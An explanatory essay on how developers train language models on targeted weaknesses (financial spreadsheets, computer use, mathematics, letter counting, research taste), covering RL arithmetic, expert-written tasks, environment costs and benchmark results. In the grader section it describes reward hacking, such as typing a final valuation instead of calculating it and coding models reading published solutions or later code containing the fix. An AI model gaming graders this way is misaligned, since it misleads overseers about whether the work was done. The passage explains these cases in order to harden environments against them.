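# Fixing the weaknesses of language models by targeted training, and what that shows about general intelligence

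## What a weakness is and what it means to spend on it

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues. People use it to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Companies improve these models partly by making them bigger and training them on more text. They also look for specific things a model does badly and pay for data and practice aimed at those weaknesses. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, described this targeted training in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter in the December 17, 2025 issue of his newsletter, The Batch.

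Ng wrote that training on the public web gave language models more breadth than earlier programs, which might only predict house prices or only play chess. Once the leading laboratories had used nearly all the open text on the web, progress became piecemeal. To make a model competent in one programming language or a niche of finance, researchers find or generate a great deal of text on the subject, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments in which it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. People read and practise far less and still cope with a far wider range of tasks. Ng did not think models were a path to human-level AI in just a few years, though he expected the piecemeal improvements to "continue to drive rapid progress".

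Models have changed a good deal in the year since Ng's letter, but developers still seem to work in much the same way. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly documented models, describes separate processes for producing training material on office files, web search, browser use and admitting ignorance, among others. The report is a useful companion to Ng's letter because most companies keep these details private.

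### How a model gets its abilities

Pretraining comes first and supplies most of what a model knows. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error is −log p, which is close to zero for a confident correct guess and about 4.6 for a token it had rated at 1 percent. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average error. The model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning because they all help it predict. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens this way, then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text in a stage called mid-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts these early stages at about 47 of the 56 days it took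 to train a mid-sized open model.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token error on different text, pairs of a prompt and a response (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026), so the model learns to respond as the examples do. The K2 team took most of its examples from recordings of other models at work. A model that imitates examples also learns patterns that nobody intended. In one large batch of coding recordings, which the team used in mid-training, the code was always in a folder called "workspace". The model then kept looking for that folder in tests where the code was somewhere else. Tasks that did not name the right folder took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40 percent.

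In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and a grader, which may be a fixed rule or another model, scores the attempts. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes a small case in which a model learned to control a robot by writing code. In each round, the model tried 16 tasks 8 times each. The training program then compared each score r with the others for the same task, which by the usual formula gives an "advantage" of (r − mean) / standard deviation. Suppose two attempts succeed and score 1, while six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The program makes the tokens of the successes more likely and those of the failures less likely, without ever showing the model a solution. If all eight attempts fail with the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from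 the task, so this kind of training has to start with tasks the model already sometimes gets right.

### Four kinds of weakness

A weakness is a kind of task that a model does badly compared with a competent person or with what its users need. What it takes to fix a weakness depends heavily on its cause, which is rarely clear from a wrong answer.

The simplest cause of a weakness is missing knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a knowledge cutoff of August 31, 2025, according to The Batch, so without a search tool it could not report the news of that September. More practice does little to fix this. When the K2 team used reinforcement learning to train a version of its model to follow instructions and admit ignorance, the model's accuracy on a test of factual recall rose only from 23.5 to 23.8 percent, while its score for declining to answer instead of inventing something rose from 15.1 to 20.8.

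A model can also have the relevant facts and lack the skill to use them. Serving a bank customer means looking up records, applying the bank's rules and taking steps in the right order, and a model that has read about all of this may still lose track of the task. On a simulated banking test, the K2 team's model scored 11.0 percent before reinforcement learning in the matching domain and 24.0 percent after it, still failing about three times in four.

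Sometimes a model has an ability that ordinary prompting does not bring out. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed information from them, so that a request to summarize an article in five bullet points might become "Help me work on this article". The sensible response is to ask what the user wants, but the seven models they tested asked on fewer than 11 percent of the vague requests and otherwise guessed. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, a single instruction encouraging questions raised the rate from 1.6 to 38.4 percent on requests whose purpose was unclear. This involved no training, so the model must already have been able to ask.

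But the instruction also made the model ask needless questions on 42.8 percent of requests that were already complete. Training raised the rate of asking on unclear requests to 88.4 percent and held needless questions to 5.2 percent. The model could already ask questions, but it seems to have had to learn when to ask them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes between eliciting an ability the model already has and teaching it a new one, and real training tends to do some of each. The K2 team saw signs of both when it trained a model for office work and sampled 32 attempts at every practice task. The success rate of a single attempt rose from 73.3 to 89.3 percent, mostly because the model now did reliably what it had previously managed some of the time. But the share of tasks on which all 32 attempts failed also fell, from 9.3 to 1.9 percent,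 so training seems to have added some new ability as well.

The remaining cause is the model's design. A model receives text as tokens, without the letters inside them. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason models "until recently" could not count the r's in "strawberry". Models also split words differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that Claude's software splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens and Gemini's into five. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) points out that reading a table, or a map drawn in text characters, also depends on what is inside the tokens.

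A second design limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. GPT-5.2 accepted at most 400,000 tokens of input, and anything beyond that had to be dropped or compressed.

Design limits can sometimes be relaxed or worked around. The K2 team lengthened its model's context window from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000 during training. Models can also make up for their inability to see individual letters by reasoning at length, though this takes more time and computation. The K2 team had a model write texts under checkable rules and kept only the texts that followed them. A limit on how often lowercase words could appear raised the median length of the model's reasoning from 3,600 tokens to 9,600.

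### Targeted investment and general scaling

Targeted investment is the use of money, data, expert labour and computing to improve a model on one chosen task or domain. For example, Ng wrote in The Batch (November 12, 2025) that one of his teams had built a decent résumé-screening program on top of a language model after "a lot of customization". General scaling means using a larger model, more text and more computing in the broad early training, with no single task in mind. It tends to improve many abilities at once.

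General and targeted training are hard to separate in an actual training run, though the difference is clear in principle. Pretraining is supposed to be the general part, but the K2 team chose its mixture of pretraining text by predicting which of three candidates would give the best benchmark scores at full size. The winning mixture had the most ordinary web text, so aiming at the tests led the team towards breadth. The team also prepared about 3.2 trillion tokens of artificial text written to display behaviours it wanted, such as planning within a fixed budget. In the Olmo 3 project, Ettinger and colleagues followed pretraining with 100 billion tokens "curated to boost target capabilities" in code, mathematics and general knowledge.

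Gains are as hard to assign to a single weakness as costs are. The K2 team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, office work, tool use, science, and following instructions while admitting ignorance, and merged them into one. The merged model scored 46.1 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of software work at a computer's command line, up from 37.8 for the original, although none of the specialists had trained for that test. The team suggests that merging helped skills carry over. Another possibility is that several of the specialists had practised working step by step with software tools, which command-line work also requires.

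An outsider cannot attempt this accounting for closed models. OpenAI credited GPT-5.2 with "improvements across the board, including in pretraining", but disclosed neither its training data nor its methods. When such a model does better than its predecessor on some task, an outsider cannot tell from the score whether the company trained it for that task specifically or the whole model improved.

### Two claims

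People often make two claims about targeted investment together. The fixability claim is that enough targeted investment can remove any identified weakness of a language model. The generality claim is that the resulting gains are progress toward general intelligence.

The word "any" makes the fixability claim strong, since a single weakness that resists all spending would refute it. But a defender can answer every failure by asking for a larger budget, because "enough" sets no limit. To be testable, the claim needs a spending limit, or at least a comparison between the cost of a repair and its value. The claim is easier to defend if engineers may change the design, for instance by replacing the tokens or redesigning the memory, but it is then partly a claim about whatever model comes next.

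Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI developers, comes close to making the fixability claim. Its *Sweatshop data is over* argues that the tacit knowledge and experience of experts "are now the bottleneck to further AI progress", and that the task is to get this knowledge into the models. Because the company has a commercial interest in this being true, there is reason to look for independent evidence, though the interest doesn't suggest the claim is false. Ng's position shows that one can expect a great deal from targeted work without accepting a strong form of the generality claim.

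Chess programs show how the claims differ. Suppose a chess program plays endgames badly. Its makers can give it tables of solved endgames, or let it play itself a few million more times, and its endgames will improve. Work like this eventually made chess programs better than every human player, so something very like the fixability claim holds for chess. But the work did not help those programs read a menu or plan a holiday. *AGI Progress Report* notes that two other specialised programs, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the Go program AlphaGo, led some observers to think AI was more capable than it was.

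The chess example does not show that the generality claim is false for language models. A chess program can only improve at chess, but a language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on one can change how it does the others.

In the reverse case, practice at chess would also make a program better at scheduling, mathematical proof and learning unfamiliar games, but one fault in its endgames would remain however large the training budget. The generality claim would be true of that program and the fixability claim false. Education similarly makes people more capable in general, but no amount of it lets them memorize a library.

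So the two claims need different evidence. Scores before and after training on the same task can help test whether a weakness is fixable, provided the test measures the task itself. The claim about general intelligence needs results on tasks that nobody trained for, and some agreement on what general intelligence is. Ng mentions a popular definition of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but complains in his New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), that the phrase "has become a term of hype".

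## How a weakness is trained away and what that costs

A financial model is a spreadsheet that calculates a company's future results from a set of assumptions. A banker can change the interest rate or the sales forecast and see how the company's value changes. Building one takes accounting knowledge, many linked formulas and careful formatting. Language models' weakness at this task is a useful example to follow from start to finish, because OpenAI has worked on it and other groups have described their own attempts in detail. No company has published its whole process for spreadsheets, but companies that sell training data describe much the same steps for law and other office work.

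### Finding the failure

The developer first needs a benchmark, a fixed set of scored test tasks. OpenAI has an internal one made up of spreadsheet tasks that a junior investment banking analyst might do. One task is to build a three-statement model, which links a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow so that a change in one carries through to the others. Another is to model a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports average scores of 59.1 percent for GPT-5.1 and 68.4 percent for GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the company put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents, and *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives an average of 87.3 percent. These are OpenAI's figures on its own tasks, and some of the rise probably comes from general improvements to the model.

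It is hard to tell from an average score what needs fixing. A low score on spreadsheet tasks could come from formulas that point to the wrong row, balance sheets that don't balance, or typed-in numbers where there should be calculations. *MBABench* (2026), a public benchmark of financial spreadsheet tasks, uses a second model to grade each finished spreadsheet against a reference solution and a list of separate criteria, so a developer can see which parts of the work go wrong. It also sorts the tasks by difficulty, from ones that need little financial expertise to ones that experienced financial modellers find hard. A model that fails the easy tasks probably can't handle spreadsheets, while one that fails only the hard tasks may need to learn more finance.

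### Hiring the experts

According to Mechanize, developers used to buy simple labelling work from people who often earned a few dollars an hour. Developers now pay professionals to write tasks, because someone who has never modelled a buyout, for example, can't write a good task about one.

El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers working on a project code-named Mercury. They came from firms such as JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, and some business school students also took part. Applicants talked to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, took a test on financial statements and then built a financial model. Those accepted earned $150 an hour. They wrote instructions in simple terms and built the matching spreadsheets for deals such as restructurings and stock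 market listings, following industry conventions for details such as margin sizes and italic percentages. A reviewer commented on each financial model, and the contractor had to fix any problems before it went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told Bloomberg that outside suppliers recruit and pay its experts.

Contractors on the project were each expected to build one financial model per week, a rate at which 100 people would produce about 5,000 in a year. A few months before the Bloomberg report, Mechanize argued that developers would need full-time specialists because even highly skilled contractors would not be enough if they worked only occasionally. OpenAI still seems to have thought part-time bankers were worth paying for.

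Rates have since risen in some fields. Recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which drew on another Bloomberg report.

### Building the environment

The model also needs an environment to practise in. Barber and Denain studied the trade in these environments for the research group Epoch AI in January 2026. They gathered information from 18 people, nine in calls and nine by text or email, who worked at companies that build environments, at the leading AI developers and at newer, smaller developers. Many of these sources sell environments, so they have an interest in making the work sound important, but they were frank about its problems.

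An RL environment consists of the actions a model can take and everything that determines their effects. For financial modelling, it could be a copy of Excel in which the model enters formulas, opens files and saves its work. One copy can serve hundreds of tasks, but it has to behave like the real program. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain that people often have an AI write a copy of a website that has too many bugs to be useful for training.

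The software also needs realistic files and messages in it. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody described a legal example. Foody is the chief executive of Mercor, which sells experts' work and RL environments to AI developers. Lawyers from large firms write up a scenario from a real project and outline all the emails, messages and documents that would have existed. AI models help fill these in, and programmers load them into copies of office software. One task is to compare the maximum liability of two oil companies under a petroleum law. Building a buyout model would require similar files, including past accounts, loan terms and perhaps an email in which the client changes the price.

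### Writing tasks and a grader

A task consists of an instruction and a grader. If the instruction is to add up revenue by region, the grader can compare the result with a reference solution. But two competent bankers may build different financial models from the same accounts, and a cell-by-cell comparison would mark good work as wrong. For tasks like this, experts write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, and a judge model checks the spreadsheet against it.

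Rubrics can go wrong in ways their writers don't expect. If a rubric gives credit for the correct final valuation, the model could type that number into the cell without calculating it and get full marks for a spreadsheet that is useless as soon as an assumption changes. This would be reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A better grader would change an assumption and check that the valuation changed too. In coding tasks, models have searched for a published solution or read later versions of the same code that already contained the fix. Barber and Denain found that people in the industry consistently named resistance to this kind of cheating as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check for it.

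Mercor tests a rubric by having the model attempt the task about ten times and scoring every attempt. People and software then check whether the better attempts got higher scores. The expert may have to revise the rubric several times before training starts.

Coding tasks are cheaper to build because programmers, unlike bankers with their spreadsheets, often publish their work with tests that can serve as graders. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a public project that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from the code-sharing website GitHub. Software kept a change only if it made a failing test pass without breaking any test that had passed. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 percent of the original collection, but nobody had to write them by hand.

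Models can write some of the financial tasks instead. In *FinEvo* (2026), a research project on financial modelling, people supplied only 11 real workbooks. The open model Qwen3.6-27B turned each into five modelling tasks and five debugging tasks. It made the tasks harder, tried to solve them in isolation and reviewed the results, going through up to ten versions of a task at first. The researchers then gave eight randomly chosen tasks to GPT-6, a stronger model, to check that they could be solved. Foody argues that this approach stops working for the most capable models, because a model can't reliably list the mistakes in work that it can't yet do well. His company, Mercor, sells human expertise, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Still, the argument seems right where experts have to judge the work, and he concedes exceptions for code and for weaker models that learn from stronger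 ones.

### Worked examples or practice

A developer can use a banker's instruction and finished spreadsheet to train a model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the spreadsheet or, better, a recording of all the steps that led to it. In RL, the model makes its own attempts, and the banker's solution only helps the grader score them. OpenAI has not disclosed how it used the Mercury spreadsheets, and it may have used them both ways.

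Worked examples make more sense than RL when a good example is easy to get and a reliable grader is not. A single good recording is enough to train on, whereas RL needs several attempts that differ in quality and a grader that can tell which are better. Examples are also easier to use, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the leaders tend to prefer them because RL is hard to run at large scale. RL is the main use of the environments these companies sell. Its attraction is that the model can find methods no expert wrote down.

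Developers often combine training on worked examples with RL. Worked examples can bring a model from never producing a balance sheet that balances to producing one occasionally, and RL can then make it do so more often. The successful attempts can become worked examples for another model.

### What a model learns from 64 attempts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL method, is based on the advantage described earlier, which is an attempt's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A larger advantage, whether positive or negative, changes the model more.

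Suppose a language model tries to build a buyout model 64 times and succeeds once. The success scores 1 and each failure scores 0, so the mean is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is the square root of 1/64 × 63/64, or about 0.124. The success's advantage is (1 − 0.016) / 0.124, or about +7.9, and each failure's is (0 − 0.016) / 0.124, or about −0.13. The 64 advantages add up to zero, but training reinforces the steps of the success about 63 times as strongly as it discourages those of any single failure.

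| Successes in 64 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +7.9 | −0.13 |
| 32 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 63 | +0.13 | −7.9 |
| 64 | 0 | none |

If all 64 attempts succeed or all 64 fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them, though the developer has still paid to run them. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

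If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^64. This is about 80 percent if the success rate is 2.5 percent, but only about 6 percent if the rate is 0.1 percent, so about 94 groups in 100 would be wasted. This fits the rule of thumb that several people gave Barber and Denain, a success rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Smaller groups need easier tasks. With eight attempts per group, as in *FinEvo*, the model needs a success rate of about 18 percent for the same 80 percent chance, at least if the grader only passes or fails each attempt.

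A rubric with partial credit helps here. If two spreadsheets both fall short of a finished buyout model but one scores 0.3 and the other 0.5, training can still push the language model toward the better one. This works only if the rubric gives partial credit for the right things.

It also helps to mix easy and hard tasks. One person in the Epoch AI study suggested including some tasks the model never solves, some it solves 5 percent of the time and some it solves 30 percent of the time. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it may start to solve ones it never solved before. Once it solves a task about 70 percent of the time, the developer might drop that task and use the computing power on a harder one. A task that nobody solves may be broken, so a second expert should attempt it without seeing the solution.

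### Testing on unseen tasks

A model that has practised on a task may do well on it without being better at financial modelling, so the developer keeps some tasks out of training. *FinEvo* uses two sets of unseen tasks. The first is 22 of the 110 tasks from the 11 workbooks, and the researchers trained the model on the other 88. The second is 297 tasks from SpreadsheetBench 2, a separate benchmark in which the model has to build financial models, fill in templates or fix errors. The researchers tested the model on this second set both before and after training.

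Results on the 297 outside tasks are better evidence than results on the 22 held-back tasks. The held-back tasks come from the same workbooks as the training tasks, so a model could do better on them by learning those workbooks' layouts. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) tests a wider range, with 1,660 spreadsheet tasks in finance, supply chains, human resources, sales and real estate.

Outside tasks can also leak into training, since a model's training data may include public exercises and their solutions from the web. To reduce this risk, finance experts wrote all 101 tasks in *MBABench-2.0* (2026) from scratch, each with a completed financial model as its reference solution. Relying on expert work makes the test expensive, as it does the training. The tasks are now public, so later models may well be trained on them too.

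### The bill for 5,000 tasks

Most of the prices people gave Barber and Denain for a single task were between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but rarely did. Barber and Denain cite Kourabi and Patel's figure of about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website. One person estimated that a good copy of a complicated product, such as the messaging program Slack, costs around $300,000.

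Most of the price of a task is pay for an expert's time. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody gave the example of a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before any profit. Project Mercury paid its bankers the same hourly rate. If each spreadsheet also took them ten hours, 5,000 spreadsheets would cost $7.5 million.

The cost of computing is harder to estimate. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated it for Mechanize in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They expected an attempt at a difficult task to soon use 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the public price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, one attempt would cost $7.50 and a group of 64 would cost $480. If a developer used the task in five training runs, the total would be $2,400.

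Suppose a developer buys 5,000 spreadsheet tasks, 500 for each of ten simulated products, such as a spreadsheet program, an email program and a financial data terminal.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tasks at $200 to $2,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Ten simulated products at $20,000 to $300,000 | $0.2 million | $3 million |
| Computing at $2,400 per task | $12 million | $12 million |
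| Total | $13.2 million | $25 million |

The computing figure could easily be several times too high, because it was a forecast and the public price of tokens includes the seller's profit. Erdil and colleagues wrote that attempts at difficult tasks typically took 100,000 tokens at the time. At that length, the same formula gives $480 per task over five runs, or $2.4 million for 5,000 tasks. For comparison, Foody said that in Mercor's actual training run on professional tasks, 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of computing raised an open model, GLM 4.7, from 4.7 to 26.6 percent on corporate law. That is about $280 of computing per task for a single run. If Mercor had charged a customer $2,000 per task, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing.

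Exclusive rights to an environment or task cost four to five times as much as shared ones, according to two founders in the Epoch AI study. Very hard tasks also cost more because they need more attempts. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, a model would need about 1,600 attempts for an 80 percent chance of at least one success. At $7.50 per attempt, that comes to about $12,000 for one task in one run. The table leaves out the salaries of the developer's own researchers and the cost of the tests.

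Erdil and colleagues concluded from their estimate that a developer who is going to spend $2,400 on computing for a task has little reason to save money by buying a bad one for $100. In August 2025 they predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it would profit if developers paid this much. The prediction seems to have been partly right. Foody gave $2,000 as an example of what a customer might pay in 2026, but he put the full range at $50 to $10,000, so there is evidently still a market for cheap tasks.

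Even the higher total, $25 million, is small for a leading developer. It is less than 0.3 percent of the $8.945 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The cost would be higher if every kind of office work needed 5,000 tasks of its own.

### The size of the market

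Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. How much the company spent is not public. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, according to the news site ForkLog. Computing still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

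Better figures are available for one seller, Mercor. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in the whole of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 percent of that, or $560 million, came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its main customers. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, so it includes the money Mercor passes on to the experts. Some of it pays for testing models rather than training them.

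Some published figures for Mercor's revenue are much larger, mostly because they are annualized, meaning that revenue from a short recent period is scaled up to a year. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026), citing a post by Foody, reports that Mercor passed $2 billion by this measure in June. The research firm Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion at the end of October. Both figures could be right even if Mercor takes in much less than $3 billion in 2026.

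Foody also said in the Sequoia Capital talk that experts in Mercor's network worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. That is about the work of 4,800 full-time employees. He added that certain labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such order would cost $100 million, roughly what Mercor received from all its customers in an average month of the first half of the year. So either orders of that size are rare or most of the tasks in them cost much less.

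Mercor has many competitors. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They believed Surge, an older supplier of expert work, had annual revenue of close to $1 billion. OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites, which would come to several million dollars at $20,000 each, and it can reuse them for later models. It was also building its own team to manage experts, which would let it avoid paying the suppliers' profit margins.

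## Which weaknesses give way to training and which resist

Developers' heavy spending on targeted training suggests that it works at least sometimes, but doesn't show how often or on which weaknesses. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than the fixability claim. Training reduces some weaknesses quickly and barely affects others, and the training methods offer clues about which weaknesses it will reduce.

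### When training should work

Targeted training is likely to fix a weakness when a person or program can tell good attempts from bad ones, the model already succeeds occasionally, the developer can get suitable data, the model's design permits the skill, and later training doesn't undo the gain.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes shortfalls in the quantity, quality and coverage of data. A developer with thousands of finished financial models may need more of them, which are usually the easiest data to buy. Or it may need better ones, or recordings of a banker building one, because finished spreadsheets don't show the steps.

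A weakness can sometimes be fixed even when a condition is missing. A model can learn from worked examples when there is no grader, and a model that can't see letters can write a program to count them. But these workarounds take effort, so the conditions are probably most useful for estimating how much effort a fix will need. A weakness that meets all of them should be fairly easy to fix, and one that meets none may take more effort than anyone would be willing to put in.

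### Mathematics

Mathematics comes close to meeting every condition. Software can check many answers, there are plenty of problems to practise on, and models could already solve some of them when RL on mathematics began.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems, shows the progress. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, can take experts weeks. In late 2025 GPT-5 Pro set a Tier 4 record by solving 6 of 48 problems, or 13 percent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). In early 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, or 38 percent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 percent.

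The last jump was smaller than it looks. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark, which *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the reference answer is wrong, so the old scores were probably too low. Models still differ widely on the corrected test, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2 percent and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0 percent.

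OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If memorized answers explained the scores, its models should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 and 11 of the 20. On the easier tiers, it did better on the problems OpenAI had access to, solving 52 percent of them against 42 percent of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are for GPT-5.4 Pro, not Astra, but Astra has also helped prove a result that was in no answer key: infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240.

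OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, RL and alignment together, and doesn't say how much of the training was mathematics. General improvement could explain a good deal. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories. A model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. (Part of this comes from comparing old models with new ones, which differ on almost everything.)

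There are also signs of specialization. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra 170 on an index of mathematical ability and 164 on an index of software engineering, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Claude models have usually been stronger in software than in mathematics, relative to their overall level. The two companies may have aimed their training at different skills, although different pretraining text could have the same effect. Most likely both general and targeted work contributed, in proportions that outsiders can't estimate.

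### Computer use

OSWorld tests whether a model can do small jobs on a desktop computer, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. When the benchmark came out in April 2024, the best system completed 12.24 percent of the tasks and people completed 72.36 percent, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. OpenAI's agent scored 38.1 percent in January 2025, according to XLANG Lab, which built the test. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5 percent on a corrected version of the test by mid-2026.

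The targeted effort here is well documented. OpenAI, for example, bought hundreds of copied websites for its models to practice on. But the models' better programming skills could also explain part of the rise in scores. Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and found that about 15 percent need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and that in another 30 percent scripts can replace much of the clicking. A model could therefore gain many points without getting better at using a mouse. The benchmark's makers also kept correcting the instructions, which may have made some tasks easier.

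The 108 tasks in XLANG Lab's second version are much harder, taking a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the originals. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old reimbursement website, and an email that arrives partway through changes the task. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the first models tested, finished 20.6 percent of the tasks and scored 54.8 percent with partial credit. To finish a task, an agent must pass all of about 27 checks. Even an agent that passed each check 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, would finish only 58 percent of such tasks.

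The agents handled clicking and coding well. But they lost track of constraints, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. So training had largely removed the original weakness, and different ones appeared on longer tasks.

A defender of the fixability claim would expect those weaknesses to improve with training too, and there are some signs of this. In September OpenAI reported 72.6 percent for Astra, up from 65.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores count partial work and cover only the tasks that run without internet access, so they aren't comparable with the 20.6 percent for finished tasks.

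### Counting letters

*From Tokens To Agents* already treats miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as a past weakness, even though letter counting seems like something training shouldn't be able to fix, since models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. No benchmark as closely watched as FrontierMath tracked this weakness from year to year, so its history is mostly anecdotal.

A model can easily get around the limit by writing the word out with spaces between the letters, so that each letter becomes its own token, and then counting those. It can learn which letters a token stands for from dictionaries and spelling lists. Spelled out, "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes at least 28 tokens instead of Claude's usual nine. A model that has a programming tool can also count the letters with a line of code.

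Targeted training would take little effort here, since a program can generate millions of words with the correct letter counts. It isn't clear which developers did this. General improvement could explain the change just as well, because a model that has learned to work through mathematics step by step is also more likely to spell out a word before answering. People discussed "strawberry" so widely online that the answer may have been in some models' training data, so random strings of letters would be a better test.

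Either way, the design limit remains. Models still need longer reasoning to work around it, and it also affects how they read tables and text maps.

### Taste and judgment

Research taste, the ability to tell which idea is worth pursuing, lacks a dependable grader. Forethought points out that there is also little data demonstrating good research taste, while data on coding is abundant.

Disagreement among judges makes training expensive. Suppose judges compare two research proposals, and each independently picks the better one with probability q. The number of judgments needed to reach a given level of confidence is proportional to q(1 − q) / (q − ½)². If q falls from 90 to 60 percent, the developer needs about 43 times as many judgments, which is expensive but possible. A bias that the judges share, such as a liking for confident prose, is a worse problem because adding more judges of the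 same kind won't remove it.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes an attempt to train a language model to propose better research ideas. The model reads a published paper and proposes a follow-up idea, and three language models judge its ideas from before and after training. Even if all three preferred the later ideas, that would mainly show that the model had learned to produce ideas that other language models rate highly. Carrying out the ideas would be a better test, but that can take months, and a field may need years to agree on which work mattered.

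Benchmark builders try to avoid the problem. In OSWorld 2.0, model judges decide only 11.53 percent of the total score, and fixed checks decide the rest. OpenAI's results also fit the idea that taste is harder to train. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the score on OpenAI's internal design tasks rose only from 47.4 to 50.0 percent, while the FrontierMath score rose by almost 15 points. This is weak evidence, since the design tasks may differ from the mathematics in ways other than requiring taste.

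### Skills the model never shows

RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Few people publish what happens without them, but *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a failed project in detail. Verma tried to train Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, to fix real bugs in complete software projects.

In the first run, the model's answers shrank within 30 steps to about four tokens and became nearly identical. Over five more runs, Verma fixed this and several other faults. One fix gave partial credit for editing files, running tests and producing a change, so that the attempts in a group no longer all scored zero. The model then made more edits and ran more tests but did not fix more bugs. The sixth run was stable for 146 steps, but only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs.

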